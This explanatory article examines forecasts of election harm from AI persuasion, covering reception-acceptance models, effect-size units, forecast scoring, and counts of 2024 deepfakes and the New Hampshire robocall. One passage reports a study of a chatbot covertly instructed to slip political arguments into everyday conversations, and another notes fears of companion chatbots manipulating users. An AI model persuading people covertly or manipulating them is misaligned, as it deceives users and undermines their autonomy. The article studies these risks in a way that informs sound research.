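# Forecasting harm from AI persuasion in the light of media effects research

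## What is being forecast and how it is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. Examples include a chatbot that argues for a candidate, an advert written by a language model, and a deepfake (a realistic image, recording or video that AI has generated or altered). The message may be honest or deceptive. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians, journalists, AI companies and academics have predicted harm from such messages, especially to elections. Media effects research, the social science of how news, advertising and campaigns affect their audiences, has addressed similar questions about older media since the 1940s and provides most of the tools for checking these predictions.

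A forecast of harm from AI persuasion has to name the event it is about. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote, and concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the large effects many people had predicted from AI did not happen. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems shifted people's attitudes further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. These findings can both be true because the first concerns effects on elections and the second concerns attitude change in a conversation.

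### From content to election result

"AI will disrupt the next election" can mean any of five things:

1. **Persuasive AI content exists.** Someone has made a message or a chatbot that could move a person who paid attention to it.
2. **Voters see it.**
3. **Attitudes move.** People who met it now think better or worse of a candidate or policy than they otherwise would.
4. **Votes or turnout move.** Some people vote differently, or vote when they would have stayed at home, or the reverse.
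5. **The result changes.** A different side wins.

Each claim requires the ones above it to be true and adds a condition, so a consistent forecaster's probabilities can't rise from one claim to the next. For the same election, a forecaster can consistently give a 99% probability that the content exists and a 1% probability that it changes the result. People often mistakenly infer a later claim from evidence for an earlier one, as when a fake video appears and a commentator warns of a stolen election. Sceptics make the reverse mistake when they argue that chatbots can't change attitudes because an election result matched the polls, which is only weak evidence on that question.

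Changing people's attitudes does not necessarily change their votes. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) reviewed his own influential theory of public opinion after twenty years and highlighted the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they choose a candidate. In Zaller's words, "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it." An experiment that ends with a question about a policy therefore measures an attitude, and the effect on votes could be much smaller.

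A voter who switches from the leader to the challenger changes the margin by two votes, while a new voter who turns out for the challenger changes it by one. If 0.5% of voters switch this way, the margin moves by one percentage point. That changes the winner only if the leader was less than a point ahead and the other side's messages have not moved a similar number of voters back. Any forecast of a changed result therefore depends heavily on how close the election would have been anyway.

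A sixth outcome is loss of trust, which can occur without changing anyone's vote. People may stop believing genuine recordings or stop trusting officials to count votes fairly. Vote shares would not measure this loss, so a researcher would have to ask people about trust directly, ideally before and after. Simon and Altay add that alarm about AI and elections could itself lower trust in democracy and satisfaction with it.

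### Receive and accept

To be persuaded, a person must first meet a message and must then be moved by it. The social psychologist William McGuire drew this distinction in 1968; as Chaiken (1980) describes it, he separated reception, which covers attention and comprehension, from yielding to what one has received. John Zaller built the distinction into his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, and Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, gives Zaller's version as a formula:

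Pr(Change) = Pr(Reception) × Pr(Acceptance | Reception)

The vertical bar means "given". If a campaign reaches 10% of voters and moves 5% of those it reaches, it moves 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5% of all voters. An AI system that is three times as persuasive but reaches a tenth as many people has 30% of the campaign's effect.

The number of people who see a message probably deserves more attention from forecasters than it gets. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that the most widely seen online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

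Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) put real numbers into the formula in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They bought adverts on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (0.9%) typed at least two messages to the chatbot. They took a lasting effect of five percentage points from a separate survey experiment, in which paid participants see a randomly chosen message and then answer questions. Multiplying the two gives about 0.04%, or some 57,000 votes if the advert reached 130 million American adults. This calculation treats the five points as a change in votes, but the experiment measured support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition.

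The product simplifies the process in several ways that matter for forecasting. McGuire later divided the process into twelve steps, from exposure through comprehension and memory to behaviour and its reinforcement (listed in The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm*). Each step depends on all the earlier ones, so if 90% of the people who reached each step passed it, only 28% would complete all twelve.

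A worse problem is that the two factors depend on each other, since the way a message reaches people affects how much it moves them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with a chatbot covertly instructed to slip arguments into everyday conversations. One arranged conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (explained below). The covert instruction raised the share of people who encountered its argument by 51 percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives a predicted average effect of 0.18, but the measured effect was 0.034, less than a fifth of that. A forecaster who combines acceptance measured in an arranged conversation with reach measured in ordinary use will overestimate the effect, because a passing remark is a weaker message than a sustained argument.

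Opposing messages also complicate the sum. Enns argues that opinion follows the proportion of messages on each side, and that the number received matters much less. Suppose 20 liberal and 10 conservative messages are in circulation. Someone who sees a tenth of them and someone who sees nine-tenths will both, on average, see two liberal messages for every conservative one. If Enns is right, two parties with equally good chatbots could reach nearly everyone and produce little net change in opinion.

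Zaller also made claims about who receives and who accepts messages, and the evidence for them is mixed. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested them on Canada's 1988 election, in which the main issue was a free trade agreement with the United States. As Zaller predicted, reception rose with political awareness: 65% of the most aware third of voters knew where the parties stood, against 30% of the least aware third. He also predicted that aware voters would be better at accepting only the messages that fitted their values, but the data did not support this. Forecasters can still multiply reception by acceptance, but this finding is a reason to be wary of assuming that well-informed voters are the ones who resist.

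"Accept" is slightly misleading because it suggests a conversion. *Basic processes of “attitude change”* (Zaller, 1992) treats a change of attitude as a shift in the balance of considerations in someone's head, which makes one answer more likely than before. A result of "5% moved" could mean that one person in twenty changed sides, or that many more people each became slightly more likely to do so.

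### One effect, several numbers

Researchers report effect sizes in units that are easy to confuse. In an invented experiment, 10,000 people are about to vote on a new bus line. Researchers pick 5,000 at random and invite them to discuss it with a chatbot that argues for "yes", and 2,000 of them do. The other 5,000 get no invitation. In the vote, 2,600 of the invited people (52%) vote yes, compared with 2,500 of the uninvited (50%).

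| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent-to-treat effect, in percentage points | 52 − 50 | 2 points |
| Effect among those who talked to the chatbot | 2 ÷ 0.40 | 5 points |
| Persuasion rate | 5 ÷ 50 | 10% |
| Intent-to-treat effect, in standard deviations | 0.02 ÷ 0.5 | 0.04 |

The intent-to-treat effect, two percentage points here, is the average over everyone the researchers invited, including the 3,000 who never talked to the chatbot. Only 40% talked, so if the invitation alone changed nobody's vote, the average effect on those who talked was 2.5 times as large, or five points. The persuasion rate leaves out people who would have voted yes anyway. That was half of the 2,000 who talked, so the chatbot persuaded 100 of the remaining 1,000, or 10% (assuming it drove nobody the other way). The standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. For a yes/no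 vote that splits evenly it is 0.5, so an effect of two percentage points is 0.04 standard deviations.

All four rows accurately describe the same 100 votes, but a firm selling the chatbot would quote the 10% and a sceptic would quote the 0.04.

"Percentage points" can also mean different things in different studies. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues found an immediate effect of about 13 percentage points, meaning that about 13 more people in every hundred supported the policy. Hackenburg and colleagues also found an effect of about 13 percentage points in their attitude experiments with AI systems, but they were measuring the change in the average rating on a 0-to-100 agreement scale. That average can rise by 13 points without many people moving from opposition to support.

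There is also no fixed conversion between units. Velez and colleagues report a covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point of support for a basic income, and an open effect of 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The open effect is therefore about ten times the covert one in standard deviations but about twenty times in percentage points. Some of this discrepancy is noise, since the 1-point estimate could plausibly be anything from about −2 to 4. But the change in percentage points also depends on how many people started near the threshold for being counted as supporters.

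The date of measurement also matters. The 13 points that Chen and colleagues measured straight after the conversation had fallen to 5 about five weeks later, and for an election the relevant figure is the one on polling day.

### Scoring a forecast

A base rate is how often, or how strongly, something happened in comparable past cases. The reference class is the set of cases the forecaster chooses for comparison. If 3 of a region's last 60 national elections had a margin under one percentage point, the base rate for such a close race is 5%. A forecaster who expects AI to move the margin by no more than a point should therefore put the probability that AI changes the winner not much above 5%.

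The arithmetic is easy once the reference class is chosen, but people who disagree about AI persuasion often disagree about that choice. A political chatbot resembles a television advert in some respects and a doorstep canvasser in others, and past effects differ between the two. Specialists can disagree widely even about familiar forms of persuasion. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate a persuasive video's effect as an unskippable YouTube advert, as a percentage of its effect in a survey experiment. The median answer was 14%, the lowest 1% and the highest 60%. For a video with a five-point effect in the survey experiment, those answers imply effects of 0.7, 0.05 and 3 points as an advert.

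Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in five of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance will happen. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Forecasters average the score over many events, and lower is better.

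Suppose some harm occurs in one of ten elections. A forecaster who said 80% every time would get a Brier score of (9 × 0.8² + 1 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 = 0.58, where lower is better. One who said 10% every time would get (9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.09. Saying 50% every time, which requires no knowledge, would give 0.25. The forecaster who said 10% is perfectly calibrated but could not tell which election would have the harm. Someone who gave that election 60% and the rest 5% would score about 0.02, so the Brier score also improves when a forecaster can tell cases apart.

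These methods cannot reliably compare forecasters on a single election. Suppose one forecaster gave serious harm a 20% chance, another gave it 2%, and no serious harm occurred. The first gave that outcome a probability of 0.80 and the second 0.98, so it favours the second by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1. The second also gets the better Brier score, but would have done so four times out of five even if 20% had been exactly right. A single outcome is strong evidence only against a very confident forecast. If the first forecaster had said 90%, the same outcome would favour the second by nearly ten to one.

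Observing more elections gives better evidence about the risk, though the gain is smaller than their number suggests. If each election independently had a 20% chance of harm from AI persuasion, ten in a row would pass without harm about 11% of the time. But elections in the same year share AI models and social media platforms, so whatever prevented harm in one may well have prevented it in the others. The dozens of elections in 2024 may therefore provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

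Many forecasts are also too vague to score. Simon and Altay quote one warning that "elections get screwed up", which gives no probability and no test for whether it came true. A forecast that AI will change an election result is hard to score even if it includes a probability, because nobody can observe the same election without the AI. A survey could test a narrower forecast, such as that 1% of voters in a named country will have a political conversation with a campaign's chatbot before polling day.

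## Forecasts about AI and elections made before the 2024 votes

Warnings that AI would damage the 2024 elections began within a year of ChatGPT's release. The campaign technologists Alexandra Lindsay and Greg Dale collected several of them in *5 Predictions About How AI Will (and Won't) Affect the 2024 U.S. Election*, which The Information published in early 2024. In June 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chair of Google, said that "the 2024 elections are going to be a mess" because social media did not protect people from AI fakes. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, expected a flood of fabrications about events such as a medical emergency involving President Biden, and said he was "completely terrified".

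Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, spoke in September 2023 of a "tech-enabled Armageddon", as Simon and Altay recount in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* (2025). Calvet-Bademunt quotes Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, calling deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb" that could "change the course of voter preferences". Neither statement includes a probability or specifies how large an effect would count as fulfilling it.

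Some warnings focused on close races. In April 2024, *Fortune* reported that the political consultants Julius van de Laar and Craig Oliver feared AI could sway one (Hetzner, 2024). Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin in 2020 by a total of 44,000 votes, so about 22,000 voters switching sides in the right places in those states would have tied the electoral college. But a race being close is no reason to expect that AI will change 22,000 votes, or that it will change them all in the same direction.

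Hany Farid, who studies digital fakes at the University of California, Berkeley, made a more careful forecast, but nobody could score it. He wrote in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* in August 2024 that such misinformation "will definitely impact the 2024 election" by an unknown amount. After the vote, Michigan Public (2024) quoted him as saying that AI had not changed the outcome but had affected people's thinking. That fits his forecast, but so would almost any result, because he had not said how small an impact would be too small to count.

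### Surveys of worry

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation first among global risks for the next two years. The Forum had surveyed over 1,400 risk specialists, policymakers and business leaders in September 2023. It called false information "one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process" in one summary, and in another attributed the growing concern largely to AI's potential to "flood global information systems with false narratives". Carolina Klint of Marsh McLennan, a consultancy that helped produce the report, told CNBC that AI could influence voters "in a way that we haven't seen before", CNBC Africa reported.

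Respondents to this survey were rating severity, though many people read the ranking as a forecast. According to IISD, a sustainable development institute, they assessed how severe each risk would be over one, two and ten years, so someone could sensibly put a risk first while thinking it unlikely. The Forum also ranked the risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, and AI-generated misinformation came second, as Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler note in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, an analysis for the Munich Security Conference (2024). That ranking is closer to a forecast, though there is no agreed test for whether misinformation has caused "a crisis on a global scale".

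AI researchers were worried too. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. Of these researchers, 86% said the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 79% said the same of the manipulation of large-scale public opinion. These were the two highest figures, above those for engineered viruses and authoritarian control.

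The figures are weak evidence about 2024, because the question covered the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues also note that respondents might rate a scenario as concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that their data cannot separate these reasons. AI researchers are well placed to judge whether persuasive content will exist, but less so to judge how many people will see it and what they will do. Over fourteen months, the date by which they expected human-level AI performance moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the wording of the question.

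Surveys of the public also cannot help a forecaster tell which harms will happen when nearly everyone is concerned about every harm listed. In the British survey *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), 87.4% of respondents said they were concerned about deepfakes affecting election results, and between 89% and 95% were concerned about each of six other consequences, including fraud, misogyny and child abuse material. Such surveys do measure worry, which may itself reduce trust in elections.

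### Six ways AI was supposed to affect elections

Simon and Altay sorted the predictions into six mechanisms. The table gives an example of each and something a forecaster could have scored. Some of the examples come from Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (July 2023) and from Carr and Köhler, who wrote in October 2024, a month before the American vote.

| Mechanism | Predicted effect | Example | What a forecaster could have scored |
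| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | False content reaches more people and crowds out the rest | Axios: by some estimates AI could soon produce 99% or more of online information | AI's share of new web pages by a set date |
| Quality | Realistic fakes persuade or deceive more voters | Jourová's "atomic bomb" | Whether a fake passes a set number of views |
| Personalisation | Messages fitted to each person persuade more | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, on "personalized 1:1 persuasion" | Whether a campaign holds AI conversations with a set number of voters |
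| New ways of getting information | Chatbots misinform voters or replace better sources | Concern about chatbots' answers to election questions | The error rate on a fixed list of questions |
| Doubt about what is real | People distrust genuine evidence, and politicians exploit this (the liar's dividend) | Carr and Köhler: the dividend grows as AI content spreads | Whether a politician dismisses a recording that experts then authenticate |
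| Relationships with AI | People trust an AI companion and adopt its views | Carr and Köhler: companion chatbots may be the "game-changer" for manipulation | The share of voters who discuss politics with a companion chatbot |

Most of the measures in the last column concern whether content exists or reaches people. They are useful, but a forecaster could predict all of them correctly and still know little about votes. Most of the examples also lack a date or a threshold. Axios came closest with its figure of 99%, but it gave no date more specific than "soon", and the share of online text that AI writes could rise enormously without changing what voters read.

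The dates of the sources that Simon and Altay list for each mechanism show when people were worrying about it. The sources for quantity, quality and personalisation are almost all from 2023, while the three for relationships with AI are one from 2016 and two from 2025. In a 2023 footnote, Simon, Altay and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier dismissed the idea of chatbots that befriend people and then misinform them as "entirely speculative". Apart from warnings like Altman's, the failed predictions for 2024 were mostly about content that people would come across, so their failure is much weaker evidence about chatbots that people talk to regularly.

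### What the sceptics predicted

That footnote is in Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), *Misinformation reloaded?*, the fullest sceptical forecast from before the votes. They expected "at best modest effects" and gave reasons for doubting each of the three main mechanisms.

On quantity, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already free and abundant, yet the average internet user saw few of them, and a small group of strong partisans and people with little trust in institutions consumed most of them. Extra supply would change little unless many people wanted misinformation and could not find it. People also have limited attention, so a new false story has to displace something else.

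Simon, Altay and Mercier based their argument about quality partly on the fact that people consume far more reliable news than misinformation, and AI can improve both. Suppose someone reads 50 reliable stories for every false one. If AI makes reliable stories 1% more appealing, and reading rises in proportion, the person reads half a story more. False stories would have to become 50% more appealing to gain as much. The paper's authors estimated that the increase in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times as large for misinformation as for reliable news. This is a good argument that AI won't fill most people's reading with falsehoods. It is less reassuring about a single fake released just before a close vote, since the harm from one well-timed story does not depend on the average ratio.

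On personalisation, they noted that language models did not hold information about individual users, and that AI did not make it cheaper to deliver a message to a chosen person. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had similarly argued that the hard part of an influence operation was distributing misinformation, not producing it, so cheaper production would help little. When Meta released its language model LLaMA in 2023, they predicted that no tidal wave of misinformation would follow.

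Like the alarmed forecasts, these were imprecise, because the sceptics set no threshold for "modest" and gave no probabilities. They did predict a direction and give reasons that others could check. Simon, Altay and Mercier also limited their claim, saying that their evidence came mostly from rich democracies with competitive media and that they could not rule out larger harm elsewhere.

An older forecast helps to separate two of the possible reasons. Hwang (2020), in *Deepfakes*, concluded that the danger was real but "somewhat narrower than is frequently portrayed". A good deepfake then needed expert staff and processors that cost thousands of dollars, while a cheap fake, such as a slowed-down video that made the American politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk, needed almost no skill or money. Hwang expected user-friendly apps to change this. The apps arrived, but Carr and Köhler report that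 conventional fakes still made up most disinformation in 2024. That suggests cost was not the main obstacle, and it fits the sceptics' view that a crude fake is usually good enough for people who want to believe it.

Carr and Köhler offer other explanations for the small effects, including new laws, safeguards at AI companies, campaigns' fear of bad publicity and the immaturity of the tools. If limited attention and demand kept the effects small, better AI will not change much, but if poor tools and cautious campaigns did, 2024 is a bad guide to later elections. The sceptics predicted the outcome correctly, though this does not show which explanation is right.

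Zeve Sanderson, Solomon Messing and Joshua Tucker took a position between the two camps in *Misunderstood Mechanics*, published by Brookings in January 2024. They thought that society had probably overestimated online misinformation in the past and might be doing so again, but that AI could still make a difference. According to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy*, the Oxford researcher Michael Osborne warned in late 2023 against people who minimised the risk, but later compared AI's contribution to misinformation with a snowball's to the ocean. He admitted that he had changed his mind, but gave no probabilities that would show by how much.

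Lindsay and Dale also doubted the worst predictions, and they made five of their own that were specific enough to examine. They predicted that there would be no large-scale personalised AI persuasion in the 2024 American campaign, and Simon and Altay's review supports this. They also expected Congress and the Federal Election Commission to restrict or label AI-generated political adverts before the vote, because almost nobody opposed the idea. Congress passed no such law. Checking their forecast that most campaigns would use AI translation would require a survey of campaigns. They expected a fake recording to affect at least one local race, a prediction with the same weakness as Farid's. They also expected the losing party to blame TikTok's algorithm.

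### Bets and scored questions

A few people made testable predictions long before 2024. In June 2018 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof bet that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world by the end of the year. According to *Wired*, as quoted by Political Wire, the video had to pass 2 million views before anyone debunked it, and Crootof would win a Manhattan cocktail. Tim Hwang, who later wrote the 2020 forecast, took the other side. If both staked a drink of equal value, Crootof presumably thought the chance was at least 50% and Hwang thought it was at most 50%, though with such small stakes they may not have considered the odds carefully.

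After that November's American midterms, InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* reported no credible evidence that deepfakes had affected them. This supports Hwang's side of the bet but doesn't settle it, because the bet covered every country. The same article warned that the danger to future elections was growing rapidly, and experts had already pointed to the next presidential race in The Next Web's *Experts warn DeepFakes could influence 2020 US election* (2018). Carr and Köhler warned similarly in 2024 that "the fuse has been lit". Any of these warnings may eventually prove right, but people can repeat a warning with no deadline at every election without ever being proved wrong. The psychologist Amy Orben has traced this habit through earlier technologies.

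Metaculus, a website where members give probabilities for future events, provides more precise forecasts. It combines them into a community prediction, which is a median that takes account of when people forecast. Five of its questions are relevant:

- In *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*, 81 people forecast whether such a video would get 2 million views in the 2018 campaign. The answer was no.
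- In *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022), 211 people forecast whether one would reach the front page of a major news source. The answer was yes.
- In *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023), 187 people forecast whether anyone in a G20 country would blame such a defeat on a deepfake before 2025. The answer was no.
- In *Will a major attack on voting systems in a G20 country* (2023), 75 people forecast whether there would be one before 2025 that was widely attributed to an AI. The answer was no.
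- In *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023), 64 people forecast whether the company would report such an attempt to influence the 2024 presidential election. The phrase is Meta's term for networks of fake accounts that mislead people about who runs them.

The community prediction on the Meta question was 66% when it closed on 31 December 2024, down from 73% in an earlier Metaculus snapshot. Metaculus scheduled the resolution for March 2025 but afterwards still listed the question as waiting for one. The other four have answers, so a Brier score is easy to calculate:

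| Question | Forecast at close | Answer | Brier score at close | Steady forecast with the same Metaculus score | Brier score of the steady forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate deepfake with 2 million views, 2018 | 20% | No | 0.04 | 23% | 0.05 |
| Deepfake damage on a front page, 2023 | 75% | Yes | 0.06 | 62% | 0.15 |
| G20 politician blames defeat on a deepfake | 1% | No | 0.0001 | 65% | 0.42 |
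| Attack on G20 voting systems attributed to AI | 0.1% | No | 0.000001 | 7% | 0.005 |
| Average | | | 0.03 | | 0.16 |

Lower is better, so an average of 0.03 at close looks superb. The last two columns show why it is misleading.

### Why closing forecasts flatter a crowd

Metaculus publishes its own "baseline score" for each question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that it compares the forecast with a 50% guess and averages the result over the question's whole life. For a yes/no question, the formula that Metaculus gives comes to:

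Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Here p is the probability forecast for the answer that turned out to be right. A 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. An 80% forecast scores 68 if it is right and −132 if it is wrong, so confident errors lower the score sharply.

On the G20 deepfake question, the crowd's final forecast was 1%. If it had forecast 1% throughout, p would have been 0.99 and the score about 99. Its actual score was −51.7, worse than the score for guessing. Putting −51.7 into the formula gives log₂ p = −1.517, so p is about 0.35. The crowd therefore scored the same as someone who gave the event a 65% chance from May 2023 to the end of 2024.

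Most of the change from a high forecast to 1% could have come from the passage of time, without any insight from the forecasters. Suppose an event is equally likely to occur on any of the 588 days the question was open, and a forecaster gives it a 65% chance at the start. If nothing happens, the forecast should fall to about 5% with a month to go and about 1% with a week to go. By late December 2024 the major elections of the year were over, so hardly any forecaster could have been far wrong.

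If the crowd's forecast had fallen along such a curve, it would have had to start at about 88% to get an average score of −51.7. The real risk varied with the election calendar, and the crowd may have changed its mind abruptly. But since both the score and the closing forecast were low, the crowd must have spent a good part of the period expecting a politician to blame defeat on a deepfake.

The fifth column of the table applies the same calculation to the other questions, giving the constant forecast that would have earned the crowd's score. The last column gives that forecast's Brier score. This only approximates the crowd's average Brier score, which depends on the full history of its predictions. On the 2018 question the constant forecast is close to the closing one, so the crowd's forecast probably changed little. On the front-page question the crowd was less confident earlier than at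 the end. The average Brier score over all four questions is 0.03 for the closing forecasts and 0.16 for the constant ones, about six times as high.

The voting-system question was about attacks on voting systems rather than persuasion. Without it, the steady forecasts average 0.21, which is not much better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

The unresolved Meta question shows how much a single result can change such an average. Its closing forecast would have a Brier score of 0.12 if the answer is yes and 0.44 if it is no. Including it would worsen the average for the closing forecasts from 0.03 to 0.04 or 0.11, respectively.

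Questions with written rules can also be hard to resolve. In *AI voice synthesis will be used to fabricate dirt*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, traders bet on whether one side in the 2024 presidential race would use a fake AI recording of an opponent as evidence of wrongdoing. They debated whether "opponent" meant a rival candidate or any disliked person, and whether to count a robocall with a fake Biden voice, which targeted an opponent but fabricated no scandal. One trader suggested "No by default", and the market later resolved No. Another Manifold market, *Will there be a major deepfake scandal*, had a stricter definition, under which a fake had to reach at least 100,000 voters and many people had to keep believing it after it was exposed. In a snapshot from before the election, traders put the chance at 26%.

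The common verdict that forecasters were wrong about 2024 therefore rests mostly on public warnings that gave no probabilities. The verdict is fair for those who predicted catastrophe, but not for the researchers who said that a thirty-year risk deserved concern. The four scored questions are too few to show whether forecasting crowds are well calibrated on this subject, and none of them measured persuasion. They covered views, headlines, a politician's excuse and an attack on voting systems, so a crowd could have answered all four perfectly without knowing whether AI had changed any votes.

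## What observers found in elections from 2024 to 2026

After the 2024 elections, academics, fact-checkers and technology companies assessed how AI had affected them. Most counted pieces of AI content, because they could collect the content but couldn't observe which votes it changed. Their counts are good evidence that AI content was scarce, and that scarcity is the best reason to think it changed few votes in 2024. The same argument doesn't apply to the American midterms of November 2026, because campaigns spent nearly $200 million on AI-generated adverts.

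### Counts of AI content in 2024

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that there would be no tidal wave of AI misinformation, and they checked that prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They judged whether each case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the year's elections worldwide was meant to deceive. They counted a fabricated clip of a candidate as deceptive, but not parody, a candidate's openly AI-translated speech or a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question.

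Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no deceptive intent. Four of the others were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 deceptive cases out of 74 political ones. Cases without deceptive intent can still cause harm. For example, someone may lose their vote because a chatbot gave them the wrong polling date, even if nobody meant to deceive them.

For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor. It was never more than a few hundred dollars. They concluded that AI had not made these deceptions possible, which seems right for the cases in the database but is less convincing as a claim about what cheap production could do. A thousand different fakes would cost $300,000 at $300 each but only $1,000 at $1 each, and a database of individual fakes that caught journalists'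 attention is poorly suited to detecting an operation of that kind.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the 78 cases worldwide in *WIRED*'s database could mean that deepfakes were rare or that the database had many gaps. They note that a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had 133 entries, though it began in September 2023. Comparing the two lists would give a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. If two-thirds of *WIRED*'s cases also appeared in the longer list, that list would seem to contain about two-thirds of all cases, implying a total of about 200. If only a third appeared there, the total would be about 400. Both lists probably draw on the same news coverage, so the estimate would still leave out fakes that no journalist noticed.

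Other counts compared AI content with cheap fakes, which are made with older, simpler methods. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, documented known misinformation about the US election and found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, cheap fakes were over 20 times as common as deepfakes. These ratios count every item equally, however many people saw it.

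Meta's figure is the most quoted and the easiest to misread. Tuquero (2024), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes the company as saying that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up "less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation". That seems to be a share of misinformation on all subjects, not just political and social ones. If a tenth of the fact-checked misinformation was political, AI could have accounted for nearly 10% of the political part. The figure also excludes anything fact-checkers didn't examine, including most private messages. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025, so it couldn't produce a comparable number for the midterms.

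The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published several reports on elections during 2024. In May its researchers listed 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024 and found signs of AI interference in 19. They saw no clear difference between the results and what polls had predicted. In September they reported 16 viral pieces of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. After the American election they found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the result, partly, they said, because they lacked data on voters' behaviour.

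Comparing election results with polls is a sensible way to check for a last-minute shock, but it works poorly for slower effects. If a fake changes how 2% of voters plan to vote in early October, the late October polls already include that change, so the result matches the polls and the effect goes undetected.

| Source of the count | What it covered | Result | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
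| Kapoor and Narayanan | AI use in *WIRED*'s database of 2024 elections | 39 of 78 cases had no deceptive intent | Cases journalists missed |
| News Literacy Project | Known misinformation about the US election | Seven cheap fakes for each AI item | How many people saw each item |
| Meta | Fact-checked misinformation on its platforms | Political and social AI content under 1% | Private messages and unchecked posts |
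| Alan Turing Institute | Viral AI content in the British, French and European votes | 27 items | Effects on voters |

People who studied particular types of content reached similar conclusions. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University who helped build a database of political deepfakes, told Tuquero there had been no "massive eleventh hour campaign" to mislead voters about polling places. The most common purpose of the deepfakes in his team's database was satire, followed by harming someone's reputation and then entertainment. A study co-written by Herbert Chang of Dartmouth College found that AI-generated images spread less than traditional memes. The US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center concluded in September 2024 that AI had not "revolutionized" foreign influence operations. A Russian network's best-known video about Kamala Harris, which accused her of a hit-and-run,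 used a hired actor.

All this suggests that few voters saw much AI content in 2024. Forecasters can't learn from any of these counts what would have happened if many had.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had commissioned the recording from a New Orleans street magician. Tuquero reports that, according to the magician, the recording took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make.

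The state's attorney general estimated the number of calls at between 5,000 and 25,000. About 124,000 people voted in the Democratic primary, more than the 88,000 that New Hampshire's secretary of state had forecast. Biden was not on the ballot, because the state held its primary earlier than the national party allowed, but supporters wrote in his name. He received about 79,000 votes to Phillips's 24,000.

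These numbers show that the call did not change the winner. It could only keep people at home, and Biden, whom it impersonated, won. If it kept Biden's supporters from voting, he would otherwise have won by more. To have prevented a Phillips victory, it would have had to keep about 55,000 of Phillips's supporters from voting, more than twice the highest estimate of the number of calls.

Turnout can't show whether the calls kept anyone from voting. Suppose there were 25,000 calls, half reached someone who planned to vote and listened to the message, and 2% of those people stayed at home. That would be 250 lost votes, or 0.2% of the turnout, whereas the official turnout forecast was wrong by 36,000. High turnout is therefore almost no evidence against an effect of this size, although people who want to dismiss the case could easily cite it.

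Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the call worked, because a recipient would have to believe that the president was personally calling to ask them not to vote. This seems too strong. American campaigns often send recorded messages from politicians, so a voter only had to believe that this was one of them. The claim that somebody could have made the call without AI is more secure, since a voice impersonator could have recorded it.

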